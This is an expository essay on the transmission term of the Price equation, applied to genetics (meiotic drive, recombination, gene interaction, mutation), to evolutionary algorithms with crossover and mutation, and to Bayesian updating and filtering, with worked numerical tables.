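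Whether the Medea allele in flour beetles affects transmission or selection depends on when offspring are counted. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, describes how a mother with one copy apparently triggers a mechanism that kills all her offspring without the allele. Meiosis is fair, so if her mate has no copy, half of her fertilized eggs carry Medea. If we count fertilized eggs as her descendants, the transmission term is zero, and the deaths count as selection among the young in the next interval. If we count adult offspring, all of them inherited Medea from her, although only half of her own alleles at that locus were Medea. Her Δz is then +0.5, the same as under perfect meiotic drive.

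### Drive at higher levels

Selection within branches of the evolutionary tree goes into the branches' transmission term, just as selection within groups did in the example of the altruists. Frank discusses a 1975 model by the biologist Leigh Van Valen, in which asexual species have a short-term advantage but are more likely to go extinct. Selection among branches favours sexual reproduction at a rate s, while sexual species within the branches give rise to asexual ones at a rate u. The share of asexual species settles at about u/s, as the frequency of a harmful mutation does. Van Valen also applied the approach to mammals. Genera of small mammals produce new genera faster than those of large mammals, but within genera there is a bias towards larger bodies.

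Frank's model of cooperation has the same structure. An individual with competitiveness z in a group with average competitiveness g has fitness (z/g)(1 − g). The first factor is the individual's share of the group's output, and the second is the output itself, which falls as members compete more. Selection within groups raises competitiveness, selection between groups lowers it, and the two balance when competitiveness is 1 − r, where r is the fraction of the variation in competitiveness that lies between groups. If r is 0.25, for example, competitiveness settles at 0.75.

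### Recombination

In a simple example, two genes lie on the same chromosome. The first has alleles A and a, and the second has alleles B and b. A haplotype is the combination of alleles on a single chromosome. At the start, half of all haplotypes are AB and half are ab. Individuals mate at random and all have the same number of offspring. Recombination is free, meaning that a parent passes on its alleles of the two genes independently.

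A quarter of the individuals are AB/AB, a quarter are ab/ab and half are AB/ab. The AB/AB individuals can pass on only AB, and the ab/ab individuals only ab. The AB/ab individuals produce AB, ab, Ab and aB gametes in equal numbers.

| Trait | Average in an AB/ab individual | Average in its eggs or sperm | Δz | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of haplotypes that are AB | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
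| Capital alleles per haplotype | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Whether recombination changes the average trait value depends on the trait chosen. Recombination lowers the frequency of AB from 0.5 to 0.375 and produces Ab and aB at 0.125 each. The average number of capital alleles stays at one, because recombination moves A and B between chromosomes without creating or destroying either.

The second result holds for any number of genes. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* treats fair meiosis as a condition on the expected frequency of each allele, and hence on any linear combination of allele frequencies, regardless of the associations between genes. The number of capital alleles is such a combination, but the frequency of AB is not, because it depends on which alleles occur together.

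Geneticists measure that association with linkage disequilibrium, D, which equals the frequency of AB times the frequency of ab, minus the frequency of Ab times the frequency of aB. D is zero when A and B occur together as often as expected by chance.

To get a general formula for the frequency of AB, let c be the probability that an egg or sperm has a new combination of the parent's alleles at the two genes. For free recombination c is one half, and for genes close together it is smaller. In AB/ab individuals, the share of AB falls from ½ in the parent to (1 − c)/2 in its eggs or sperm, so Δz is −c/2. Individuals with Ab/aB have no AB haplotype of their own but produce some by recombination, so their Δz is +c/2. All other individuals have a Δz of zero. Under random mating, the frequency of AB/ab individuals is twice the product of the frequencies of AB and ab, and the same rule applies to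 Ab/aB. Adding the two contributions gives

E(wΔz) = −cD

when there is no selection. In our example D is 0.25 and c is 0.5, so the term is −0.125. With c = 0.01 it would be only −0.0025.

Recombination multiplies D by 1 − c each generation. With free recombination, the frequency of AB falls from 0.5 to 0.375, then to 0.3125, and approaches 0.25. At 0.25, the transmission term is zero because recombination, though still as common, creates as many AB haplotypes as it breaks up. If the population had started with only Ab and aB, D would have been −0.25 and the frequency of AB would have risen from zero to 0.125 in the first generation.

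*Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) suggests that the original Price equation cannot represent recombination, because a genotype can come only from its own ancestral type or from a mutation. It points to the extension that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009) made for cases such as immigration in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*. Recombination doesn't need that extension, because the members can be individuals, as in the example, and every egg or sperm comes from exactly one of them.

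Even if the members are haplotypes, we can divide the credit for an Ab haplotype between its two sources. On average, the descendants of AB then have 0.25 fewer capital alleles than their ancestors, and those of ab have 0.25 more. The transmission term for the number of capital alleles is still zero, but now because these two changes cancel.

### When genes interact

Many traits depend on combinations of alleles, and recombination can change the average of such a trait. Suppose an alga has one copy of each gene, and A and B each add 1 mm to its length, with a further 4 mm when both are present. The lengths above the minimum are then 0 mm for ab, 1 mm for Ab, 1 mm for aB and 6 mm for AB. From the same starting point as before, the average falls from 3 mm to 2.5 mm in one generation without selection or mutation. The transmission term is −0.5 mm, which is the extra 4 mm multiplied by −cD. If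 the population had started with half Ab and half aB, the average would have risen from 1 mm to 1.5 mm. So whether recombination raises or lowers the average depends on how the alleles interact and which combinations are already common.

Interaction between the two copies of a single gene has a similar effect. A farmer grows hybrid maize in which every plant is Aa and yields 10 units, while AA and aa plants would yield 6. If she sows seed from this field, a quarter of the new plants are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa, so the average yield is 8. The transmission term is −2, though meiosis was fair and the frequency of A is still one half. If the plants mate at random from then on, the average stays at 8. If they self-fertilize instead, it falls to 7 in the next generation. Frank includes mutation, non-random mating and both kinds of gene interaction among the things that enter the transmission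 term.

Geneticists can keep much of this out of the term by tracking a trait's breeding value, which is the sum of the average effects of an individual's alleles. Frank (1997) explains in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis* that the transmission term for breeding value is zero in many genetic problems if those average effects stay constant. Biased mutation can still make it non-zero, and so can changes in the average effects, which depend on the other alleles in the population.

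For example, suppose a plant has red flowers if it has at least one A, and white flowers otherwise. Replacing an a with an A changes the colour only if the plant's other copy is a, so under random mating the average effect of the replacement equals the frequency of a. If selection raises the frequency of A from 0.5 to 0.6, the number of A copies per plant rises by 0.2. Each copy had an average effect of 0.5 before selection, so the selection term for breeding value is 0.10. But the share of red plants rises by only 0.09, from 0.75 to 0.84. The transmission term is −0.01, because the average effect of an A fell from 0.5 to 0.4 as A became more common.

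In this example, selection caused the change in the transmission term. Queller (2017) discusses a similar case in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*. When a population has too many females, mothers who produce more sons have an advantage. As sons become more common, they face more competition and the advantage shrinks. The geneticist R. A. Fisher attributed such indirect effects to a change in the environment instead of to selection, which puts them in the second term. Queller concedes that this is a bit of a cheat but thinks it worthwhile because the first term then represents the direct effect of sorting by fitness.

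### Is the genetic term usually near zero?

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that the average transmission term in genetics is zero except in special cases, because cells copy DNA faithfully, meiosis is fair and mutations are random with respect to function. He concludes that a sustained change in an organism's traits implies selection, whereas a change in culture might come from transmission.

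The transmission term for allele frequencies is tiny unless there is drive. In the example of the harmful allele, it was never more than ten millionths. But the selection term was no larger when the allele was at its mutation-selection balance, and it was smaller when the allele was rarer than that. So a tiny transmission term can be half of the explanation for an allele's frequency.

The claim is least convincing for visible traits, as the maize example shows. Queller writes that ignoring the transmission term for these traits would be "foolish and inaccurate". Parents with extreme traits tend to have less extreme offspring, partly because their genes recombine with those of less extreme mates and partly for the reason that applied to the gardener's cuttings. According to Queller, the standard theorems about selection all require the transmission term to be near zero, or at least uninteresting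 enough to set aside. Using breeding values makes this assumption more reasonable.

When the trait is fitness itself, the average effect of random mutation is not zero, because a blind change to a working gene is more likely to damage it than to improve it. In the review of biological theory in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects mutation to lower average fitness for this reason. If we use fitness as the trait in the example of the harmful allele, the selection and transmission terms at the balance are about +0.0000001 and −0.0000001 for one gene. With 10,000 such genes whose effects add up, mutation would lower average fitness by about 0.1% per generation if selection stopped.

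Nettle's inference about adaptation can still hold after this correction. We can credit selection with the streamlined body of a fish even if the transmission term isn't zero, as long as transmission doesn't tend to produce streamlined bodies. The case for selection is stronger if transmission usually damages working designs.

However, a negative transmission term can affect which genotypes prevail. In a model that Harris reviews, fitness forms a peak over the space of possible genotypes, and mutation scatters offspring around their parents. Suppose that this space has two dimensions, and that one peak has a maximum fitness of 2 and a width equal to the distance that a typical mutation moves offspring. Once mutation and selection balance, a population on this peak has an average fitness of about 0.76. A second peak is half as high and ten times as wide, and a population on it has an average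 fitness of about 0.90. The population on the lower peak therefore outgrows the one on the higher peak, because mutation reduces its offspring's fitness less. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments in which it occurred in viruses.

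## Exploration that the average conceals

A mutation that is as likely to raise a trait as to lower it has no expected effect on the trait's average, so its expected transmission term is zero. But it can produce variants that are new to the population, and later selection depends on such variants. Whether this exploration appears in the transmission term depends on the trait we choose.

### Squared distance from a fixed point

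Suppose four snails with 10 mm shells have one offspring each, and the offspring's shells measure 9, 10, 10 and 11 mm. The average is still 10 mm, and both terms of the Price equation are zero. If the trait is instead the squared distance from 10 mm, it is 0 for every parent and 1, 0, 0 and 1 for the offspring, so the transmission term is 0.5.

We would get the same answer from any other fixed point. Measured from 8 mm, every parent has a squared distance of 4, and the offspring have 4, 4, 1 and 9, which average 4.5. In general, if mutation adds a random amount δ to z, the squared distance from a fixed point a changes by

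(z + δ − a)² − (z − a)² = 2δ(z − a) + δ²

When δ averages zero for every value of z, the first part also averages zero, leaving only the average of δ². This is the variance of the mutations, which is positive whenever mutations occur. If a fraction u of offspring mutate, and each mutation adds or subtracts c with equal probability, the term is c²u, as Frank finds in a model of stabilizing selection.

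The point from which distance is measured has to stay fixed. Mann suggests using the squared distance from the population's current average as the trait, because the average of that squared distance is the variance. This works if the population's average doesn't move. But suppose one parent has z = 0, the other has z = 10, and only the second reproduces, making perfect copies. Both parents were 5 away from the old average and the copies are at the new one, so the squared distance falls from 25 to 0. The selection term is zero because both parents had the same squared distance, so the whole loss of variance goes into the transmission term, although selection caused it.

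### Bias and exploration

Transmission bias is an average difference between descendants and ancestors, and exploration is the production of new variants. Either can occur without the other. In the table, four snails with shells of 9, 9, 11 and 11 mm each have one offspring.

| Offspring of the four snails, in order (mm) | Average difference from parent | Variance of the differences | Transmission term for squared distance from 10 mm | New sizes |
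|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 12, 12 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 10, 12 |
| 8, 10, 10, 12 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 8, 10, 12 |
| 9, 11, 11, 11 | +0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | none |
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | none |

No single column is enough to identify exploration. The squared distance rises by the same amount whether every shell grows by 1 mm or shells vary at random. The variance of the differences distinguishes these two cases, but it is largest in the last row, where two families swapped sizes and no new sizes appeared.

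The variance has to come from individual offspring, because Δzᵢ in the Price equation is already an average over all of i's descendants. If a snail has one offspring 1 mm larger than itself and another 1 mm smaller, its Δz is zero, and so is the square of its Δz, even though both offspring differ from their parent.

### How exploration reaches the selection term

Suppose a trait z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that 0 is also the best value. Under Gaussian stabilizing selection with a squared width of 4, the number of offspring is proportional to exp(−z²/8), so a member at z = 2 has about 61% as many as a member at z = 0. Selection keeps the distribution normal and changes its variance from V to 4V/(V + 4), which reduces it from 1 to 0.8. Mutation then adds an independent, normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance 0.2, which brings the variance back to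 1.

If the trait is z, the selection and transmission terms are both zero in every generation. If the trait is z², the selection term is −0.2 and the transmission term is +0.2.

Without mutation, 1/V rises by a quarter in each generation. After 20 generations it has risen from 1 to 6, so the variance V is about 0.17. Suppose the best value now changes from 0 to 2. The average moves a fraction V/(V + 4) of the way towards it in one generation. A population that has kept mutating moves by 0.4, while a population without mutation moves by only 0.08. The mutating population covers half the distance in a little over three generations, and the other takes 24.

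The transmission term for the average is zero in both populations throughout. The difference between 0.4 and 0.08 comes entirely from the selection term, because selection acts on variants that mutation produced in earlier generations. The same calculation applies to the random noise that engineers build into tracking filters, and a similar one applies to the noise from training a model on small batches of data.

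We can't tell from the variance how large the individual mutations are. The transmission term for z² is 0.2 if one offspring in twenty mutates by 2 in either direction, and also if every offspring mutates by about 0.45. Mann notes that traits built from higher powers describe more of a distribution's shape. The average fourth power of the mutations is 0.8 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

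### An experiment with an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good solutions by keeping a population of candidates, scoring each one with an objective, and making new candidates from the better ones. Crossover combines parts of two parents, and mutation makes random changes. If the trait is the score, the transmission term contains the effects of both crossover and mutation.

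*Visualizing Evolvability with Price's Equation* (Potter, Bassett and De Jong, 2003) splits the transmission term into one part for each operator to study why some populations stop improving too early. The method compares scores before and after each operator. For example, if a parent scores 100 and its child scores 90 after crossover and 95 after mutation, crossover's effect is −10 and mutation's is +5.

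A year later, *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation* added the variance of these effects across individual children. Bassett, Potter and De Jong argued that exceptional individuals drive progress, so an operator can be essential even if its average effect is close to zero.

They tested this on the Schwefel function, a standard test problem with many peaks, whose second-best peak is far from the best one. With n variables, the score is

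f(x) = 418.9829n + Σ xᵢ sin(√|xᵢ|)

They used 30 variables, each between −500 and 500, which gives a maximum of about 25,139. In each generation, 500 parents produced 1,000 children, and the best 500 children became the next parents, a scheme written as (500, 1000) selection. The unusually large population reduced the noise in the estimates. Crossover, applied at a rate of 0.6, swapped a stretch of the list of variables between two parents. Mutation added a normally distributed amount to every variable, with a standard deviation that was fixed at 1 in 100 runs and adapted during the search in another 100.

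Both versions appeared to reach the best score consistently, but the one with fixed mutation got there sooner.

| Mutation | Operator | Average effect on score | Spread of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Crossover | Near zero | Wide at first, then quickly narrower |
| Fixed | Mutation | Near zero | Very narrow |
| Adaptive | Crossover | Near zero | Wide until about generation 50 |
| Adaptive | Mutation | Clearly negative | Wider than with fixed mutation, and partly above zero |

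In the runs with fixed mutation, crossover and mutation differed in the spread of their effects, although the averages alone suggested that selection produced all the improvement. An effect one standard deviation above crossover's average was close to the gain from selection in each generation. Bassett and colleagues concluded that crossover did most of the early exploring while mutation made small local improvements. Adaptive mutation explored more than fixed mutation but also did more damage, and they think it slowed the search because crossover first had to repair that damage.

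The function's shape supports their reading of the runs with fixed mutation. For each variable, the best value is about 421 and the second-best peak is at about −303. Mutations with a standard deviation of 1 can't cross that gap. But with random starting values, about a fifth of the parents begin on the slopes of the best peak for any given variable, and crossover can combine their good values.

Crossover had such a small average effect because the Schwefel function is a sum with a separate term for each variable. When two parents swap some variables, their two children have the same combined score as the parents. Crossover's average effect over both children is therefore zero however useful it is, just as recombination left the average number of capital alleles unchanged. The separate terms make the function a good demonstration, but also an easy problem for crossover, because a good value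 of one variable is good in every combination. Crossover might have done worse on a function whose variables interact.

The experiment also can't show how much each operator contributed to finding the optimum. Bassett and colleagues report no runs with crossover or mutation switched off, and the spread of an operator's effects is only indirect evidence that it found better candidates. They plotted one standard deviation on either side of the average, which indicates how many children improved only if the effects follow a bell curve, and they warn that this is not always a good assumption. It fails completely for a parent exactly at the highest peak, where we calculate that fixed mutation lowers the score by about 3.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, even though every mutation makes the score worse.

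In a later paper, *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection* (2005), Bassett, Potter and De Jong moved from the spread to the best candidates. They point out that users of these algorithms want the best candidate, not a good average, and they apply the equation to the upper tail of the population. In *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization*, Bashir (2011) monitored crossover's separate contribution to detect when a population had converged.

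### Altenberg's transmission function

The theoretical biologist Lee Altenberg had already analyzed the upper tail in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (1995). Researchers often explained the success of genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary algorithm, with the Schema Theorem, which states that combinations of genes with above-average scores tend to spread. Altenberg objects that they can spread even when the search is useless. Suppose one genotype has a high score and all the others have the same low score. Once the population contains the good genotype, its gene combinations will spread, but new genotypes that contain them are no more likely to score well than other new genotypes.

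Altenberg describes the operators with a transmission function, T(x ← y, z), the probability that parents of types y and z produce an offspring of type x. If we also know the trait and who reproduces, we can calculate the transmission term from this function. The term is a single number, whereas the function gives the probability of every possible type of offspring, including the rare ones.

To measure the quality of a search, he sets the trait to 1 for members that score above a threshold and to 0 for the rest, so its average is the share of the population above the threshold. In a simplified example, the threshold is 4 and each child has one parent. Half of the parents score 1 and half score 3. The number of children is proportional to the parent's score, so those that score 3 have three quarters of the children.

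| Chance that a child of a parent scoring 1 exceeds 4 | Chance that a child of a parent scoring 3 exceeds 4 | Share of all children above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4% |
| 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5% | 1% | 2% |

No parent exceeds 4, so the selection term is zero and the last column is the transmission term. If all parents had the same number of children, the share would be 3% in every row. Choosing better parents raises the share in the first row, where they are more likely to have exceptional children, leaves it unchanged in the second, and lowers it in the third.

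Altenberg's general result has the same structure. The share of offspring above the threshold is the sum of three parts: the share that random search would find, the operators' average advantage over random search before selection, and the covariance between parents' fitness and their chance of having offspring above the threshold. An algorithm beats random search when the last two parts add up to more than zero. It could do this without any covariance if its operators already had an advantage, but selecting parents would then contribute nothing. The result covers one generation at a time, and the last two parts change as the population evolves.

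The covariance depends on how well the operators suit the problem. Altenberg gives the example of a function of two variables that has more than 500 peaks when mutation makes only small changes. The peaks repeat at intervals of about 1/2 in one variable and 1/10 in the other. If mutation can also shift the variables by those intervals, the search can move from one peak to the next, and there are very few peaks left where it can get stuck. Both kinds of mutation occur without regard to whether a particular change will help, but the second is based on knowledge of how the peaks are spaced.

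Researchers often measured the ordinary correlation between the scores of parents and offspring instead. Altenberg constructed two cases where this correlation is misleading. In the first, every offspring's score is exactly the average of its parents' scores. The correlation with the parents' average is perfect, but no offspring can score higher than the best member of the first generation. Under random mating without selection, the variance halves each generation. If it starts at 1, the transmission term for the squared distance from a fixed point is −0.5, while the term for the average score is zero, as it was with blind mutation.

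In the second case, all parents have offspring with the same average score, so parent and offspring scores are uncorrelated. But the distribution of offspring scores becomes more skewed as the parents improve, and a constant proportion of offspring beat their parents. If that proportion is 1%, improvement can continue until scores are about 15 times the offspring average. Improvement continues this way as long as the operators alter only a small share of the offspring, so that good parents also leave exact copies.

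These cases show that the chance of exceptional offspring matters more than the average offspring score. Altenberg therefore recommends estimating the whole distribution of offspring scores for parents with given scores. He conjectures that the critical factor is how quickly offspring become less likely to beat their parents as the parents' scores rise. This seems plausible, but the paper gives no proof or experiment to support it.

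### A Price equation for whole distributions

Mann's version of the Price equation gives the change in every type's share, and it works for traits with no natural numerical order, such as colour. A shop has four red, four green and four blue balls, and a child picks the four red ones. If we number the colours 0, 1 and 2, the average for the child's balls can be higher than, lower than or the same as the average for all the balls in the shop, depending on which number red gets.

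Mann instead represents each colour by a list with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere: red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1). The average of these lists gives the share of each colour. If half of the chosen red balls then turn green, the terms are:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection term | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Transmission term | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Total change | +1/6 | +1/6 | −1/3 |

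Each column is an ordinary Price equation in which the trait is 1 for that colour and 0 for the others. If the red balls had turned yellow and we had included yellow on the list, a fourth column would show the share of yellow balls rising from zero to one half through transmission alone.

We can also divide a numerical trait into ranges, such as below −1, from −1 to 1, and above 1 in the example of stabilizing selection. Mutation moves about 2.7% of the population into each outer range and 5.4% out of the middle one, so the transmission term is about (+0.027, −0.054, +0.027), although the average doesn't change. Mann regards the choice of ranges as a modelling decision. Wider ranges hide more, because a mutation that stays within its range doesn't change the transmission term.

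Changes in opposite directions can still cancel. If half of the red balls turn green and the same number of green balls turn red, every entry in the transmission term is zero. To detect the swap, we need to know how often each type produces each other type, which Altenberg's transmission function specifies.

### How to detect exploration

The variance of the whole population is not a reliable measure of exploration, because selection can raise it as well as lower it. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari, 2025) shows that selection raises the variance of log fitness when the distribution has a long upper tail. For example, if 1% of a population has a trait value of 10 and the rest have 0, doubling the offspring of that 1% raises the variance from 0.99 to 1.94 without producing any new trait values.

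The same paper gives an example of variation without useful exploration. Ahmed and colleagues simulated about a million individuals with mutation rates and effects based on influenza. Every individual started with a fitness of 1, and a fifth of offspring received a harmful mutation. Average fitness settled at 0.8 and its variance at 0.035. Mutation kept producing variants, but none had a fitness above 1.

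A check for exploration should therefore cover the average, the spread, the upper tail and the support (the set of types with non-zero weight).

1. Match each descendant with its ancestor and record the difference before doing any averaging. If several operators act in turn, record the change after each one.
2. Take the average difference over all descendants. This is the transmission term for the average, and it measures bias. If it is zero, go on to the other steps.
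3. Calculate the variance of the differences around that average. If it is zero, every descendant changed by the same amount or not at all. If it is positive, descendants may be new variants or may only have swapped existing types.
4. Count the descendants that beat a threshold, such as the best ancestor's score, and check whether better ancestors produce more of them. Repeat the count as the population improves, because the chance of beating the best usually falls.
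5. List the types present before and after. Any new type is exploration, even if it is worse than the old ones. State how finely you divide the types, and use the actual population instead of a fitted bell curve, since a bell curve gives some weight to every value from the start.
6. To find out whether the exploration was useful, run the process again without the operator and compare the selection terms in later generations.

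## Bayesian inference: an empty term and how it fills

In exact Bayesian updating, the transmission term is zero. The members of the population are rival hypotheses, and each hypothesis's share is its probability. New data change the shares but not the hypotheses themselves. For example, a coin toss can change the probability of the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, but it doesn't change the 70% figure in that hypothesis.

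### Hypotheses as members

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes out the match with the Price equation. Let qᵢ be the prior probability of hypothesis i, meaning its probability before the data arrive, and let L̃ᵢ be its likelihood. Its relative fitness is its likelihood divided by the average likelihood:

wᵢ = L̃ᵢ / Σ qⱼL̃ⱼ

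Frank calls wᵢ the normalized likelihood. The posterior probability, which takes the data into account, is q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ. This equation is Bayes' theorem, and it also defines relative fitness.

Now let the trait be θᵢ, the parameter value that defines hypothesis i. The posterior share of hypothesis i descends from its prior share, and both belong to the same value of θ. So Δθᵢ is zero for every i, and

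E(wΔθ) = Σ qᵢwᵢ × 0 = 0

The same proof works for any fixed property of a hypothesis, such as θ², or a trait that is 1 if θ exceeds 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Only selection can therefore change the mean squared distance of θ from a fixed point, the probability that θ exceeds 0.6, or the list of hypotheses. Selection only reweights existing hypotheses, so exact updating never adds new ones.

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, with equal prior probabilities, and the first toss is a head.

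| Bias, θ | Prior, q | Likelihood of a head | Relative fitness, w | Posterior, q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.333 |
| 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.467 |

The average bias rises from 0.5 to 0.553. The selection term is (0.6 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 + 1.4 × 0.7)/3 − 0.5 = 0.053, which is the whole change. No hypothesis has a bias of 0.553, so the average can take a new value without any new hypothesis.

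In *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), Marc Harper noted the match between Bayesian inference and the discrete replicator equation, a biological model of selection without mutation. The equation multiplies each type's share by its fitness and divides by the average fitness. The same analogy led Shalizi to his results about updating in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009).

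Harper treats Bayesian inference as the special case. In biology, a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, whereas a coin with a bias of 0.7 has the same chance of landing heads whatever anyone believes. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) adds that many systems grow in proportion to something and are then rescaled to a fixed total, but few of them perform inference.

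### Traits that depend on the other hypotheses

The proof fails if the trait is the normalized likelihood itself, because that is a hypothesis's likelihood divided by the current average likelihood. The average of the normalized likelihood is one before every toss. Since this average never changes, the two Price terms must cancel.

| Bias | Normalized likelihood for the first toss (a head) | For the second toss, if a head | For the second toss, if a tail |
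|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Average, weighted by the posterior after the first toss | 1.107 | 1 | 1 |

The first toss raises the average from 1 to 1.107, a selection term of 0.107. Recalculating the trait for the second toss brings the average back to 1, so the transmission term is −0.107. This total is the same whether the second toss is a head or a tail, but the changes for individual hypotheses differ greatly. A second head lowers the trait value of the 0.7 hypothesis by 0.13, while a tail lowers it by 0.73 and raises the value of the 0.3 hypothesis by 0.97.

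*The Price equation program* interprets the second term here as a change in the frame of reference. That seems right, since nothing has undone what we learned from the first toss. Hypotheses that predict well now make up more of the population, so a hypothesis has to predict better than before to count as above average.

Frank gives another example from variational Bayes, a method for cases where the sum in Bayes' theorem is too hard to calculate. The method picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the one with the highest score. The score is the average log-likelihood minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior, a measure of how far the new distribution q̂ has moved:

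D = Σ q̂ᵢ log(q̂ᵢ/qᵢ)

Frank makes the average trait equal to this score by giving each hypothesis the trait log L̃ᵢ before the update and log L̃ᵢ − log(q̂ᵢ/qᵢ) after it. The transmission term is then −D. With the exact posterior for the coin, the selection term is 0.113, the transmission term is −0.055 and the score rises by 0.058. The transmission term penalizes moving away from the prior, much as weight decay penalizes large parameters in a neural network.

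### When the true hypothesis is missing

A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. Suppose the coin has two heads and lands heads 100 times in a row. The data are about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as probable under a bias of 1 as under a bias of 0.7, but someone who gave the two-headed coin a prior of zero will end up almost certain that the bias is 0.7. With a prior of one in a million, the true hypothesis would have overtaken 0.7 after 36 heads.

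Shalizi studied what happens in the long run when every hypothesis with any prior weight is false. He measures each hypothesis by its divergence rate h, which is the average amount per observation by which its log-likelihood falls short of that of the true process. If the coin's true bias is 0.9, the rates are:

| Bias | Divergence rate, h | Excess over the best available | Typical change per toss in weight relative to 0.7 |
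|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.116 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.252 | × 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.794 | 0.678 | × 0.51 |

Shalizi proved the general result that a hypothesis's posterior weight shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its divergence rate and the lowest available. Any set of hypotheses whose lowest divergence rate is above that minimum loses all its probability in the limit. Updating therefore finds the least bad of the available hypotheses entirely by selection.

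The proofs don't require independent observations, but they do require each hypothesis's log-likelihood, relative to the truth, to settle to a steady rate per observation. They also require at least some hypotheses to have a finite divergence rate. If the coin lands on its edge and every hypothesis gave that outcome zero probability, applying Bayes' theorem means dividing by zero.

The prior also mustn't give too much weight to hypotheses that fit the past perfectly and then fail, such as the hypothesis that the tosses so far will repeat forever in the same order. This hypothesis fits the data until the pattern breaks, and then another of the same kind takes its place. Shalizi's conditions involve both the prior and the process that produces the data, and he doubts that, with his methods, conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence.

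Predictions can become accurate even when no hypothesis is true. Shalizi's main example is a sequence of zeros and ones in which every run of ones has an even length. His hypotheses are Markov chains, which predict the next symbol from a fixed number of previous symbols. All of them are false, because a run of ones can be longer than any fixed memory, and the remembered symbols then don't show whether the run's length so far is odd or even. But chains with long enough memories come arbitrarily close to the true process, so the lowest divergence rate approaches zero as memory length increases.

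Shalizi also proved that the squared Hellinger distance between predicted and true probabilities, which adds up the squared differences between their square roots, eventually stays at or below the lowest divergence rate. This error therefore falls to zero for the zeros and ones. For the coin with a bias of 0.9, the upper bound is 0.116 and the error settles at about 0.066.

The best single hypothesis may still predict worse than a mixture. If the coin's true bias is 0.6 and the hypotheses are 0.5 and 0.7, their divergence rates are 0.0201 and 0.0226, so Bayesian updating eventually puts all the weight on 0.5. Equal weights on the two hypotheses would have given the correct probability of heads, 0.6.

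*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that some other rules can do better than Bayes' rule in such cases. Under one such rule, the learner moves only a small fraction γ of the way from the old probabilities to the Bayesian ones after each observation. With a constant γ the learner's beliefs never settle, but the smaller γ is, the more time they spend near the mixture closest to the truth. Like Bayes' rule, this rule changes only the weights of the hypotheses. It gives each one a relative fitness of 1 + γ(L − 1), where L is its normalized likelihood. The transmission term is therefore zero here too, so a zero term doesn't show that a learner is Bayesian.

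### Adding a hypothesis

None of these rules can give weight to a hypothesis that isn't on the list, so philosophers have proposed separate rules for adding one. The first, usually credited to Abner Shimony, is to reserve some probability from the start for a "catch-all" hypothesis that all the named ones are false.

Suppose the three biases each have probability 0.3 and the catch-all has 0.1. When somebody thinks of a bias of 0.9, this new hypothesis can take half of the catch-all's probability. Let the trait be 1 for a bias of 0.9 and 0 for every other hypothesis. The trait's average then rises from 0 to 0.05, entirely through transmission, because the new hypothesis descends from the catch-all.

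The catch-all is hard to update. To revise its probability after a toss, we need to know how likely a head is if none of the named hypotheses is true, and there is no obvious number to use.

Under a second rule, often called reverse Bayesianism, each existing hypothesis loses the same fraction of its probability, so the ratios between them don't change. If three hypotheses each have probability 1/3 and a new one gets 0.1, each of the three drops to 0.3. We can count the new hypothesis as a descendant of the old ones, which puts it in the transmission term, or we can say it has no ancestor, which requires the extra term that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith added for immigrants.

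The ratio rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get. Someone who thinks of a bias of 0.9 because nine of the last ten tosses were heads also has to decide whether those tosses can count as evidence for it.

### When the hidden quantity moves

The coin's bias has been constant so far. A filter is a procedure for estimating a quantity that changes between observations, such as a ship's position. It alternates between an update step, which is ordinary Bayesian updating, and a predict step, which allows for how the quantity may have changed.

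The coin example becomes a filter if, after each toss, there is a 30% chance that somebody swaps the coin for one drawn at random from a box. The box holds equal numbers of coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A coin with a bias of 0.7 then has "descendants" with an average bias of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64.

| Bias before the possible swap | Probability after a head | Average bias after the possible swap | Δz | Probability of this bias after the possible swap |
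|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.36 | +0.06 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.7 | 0.467 | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.427 |

The transmission term is 0.2 × 0.06 − 0.467 × 0.06 = −0.016. Over the full cycle, the selection term is 0.053, and the average bias rises by 0.037 to 0.537.

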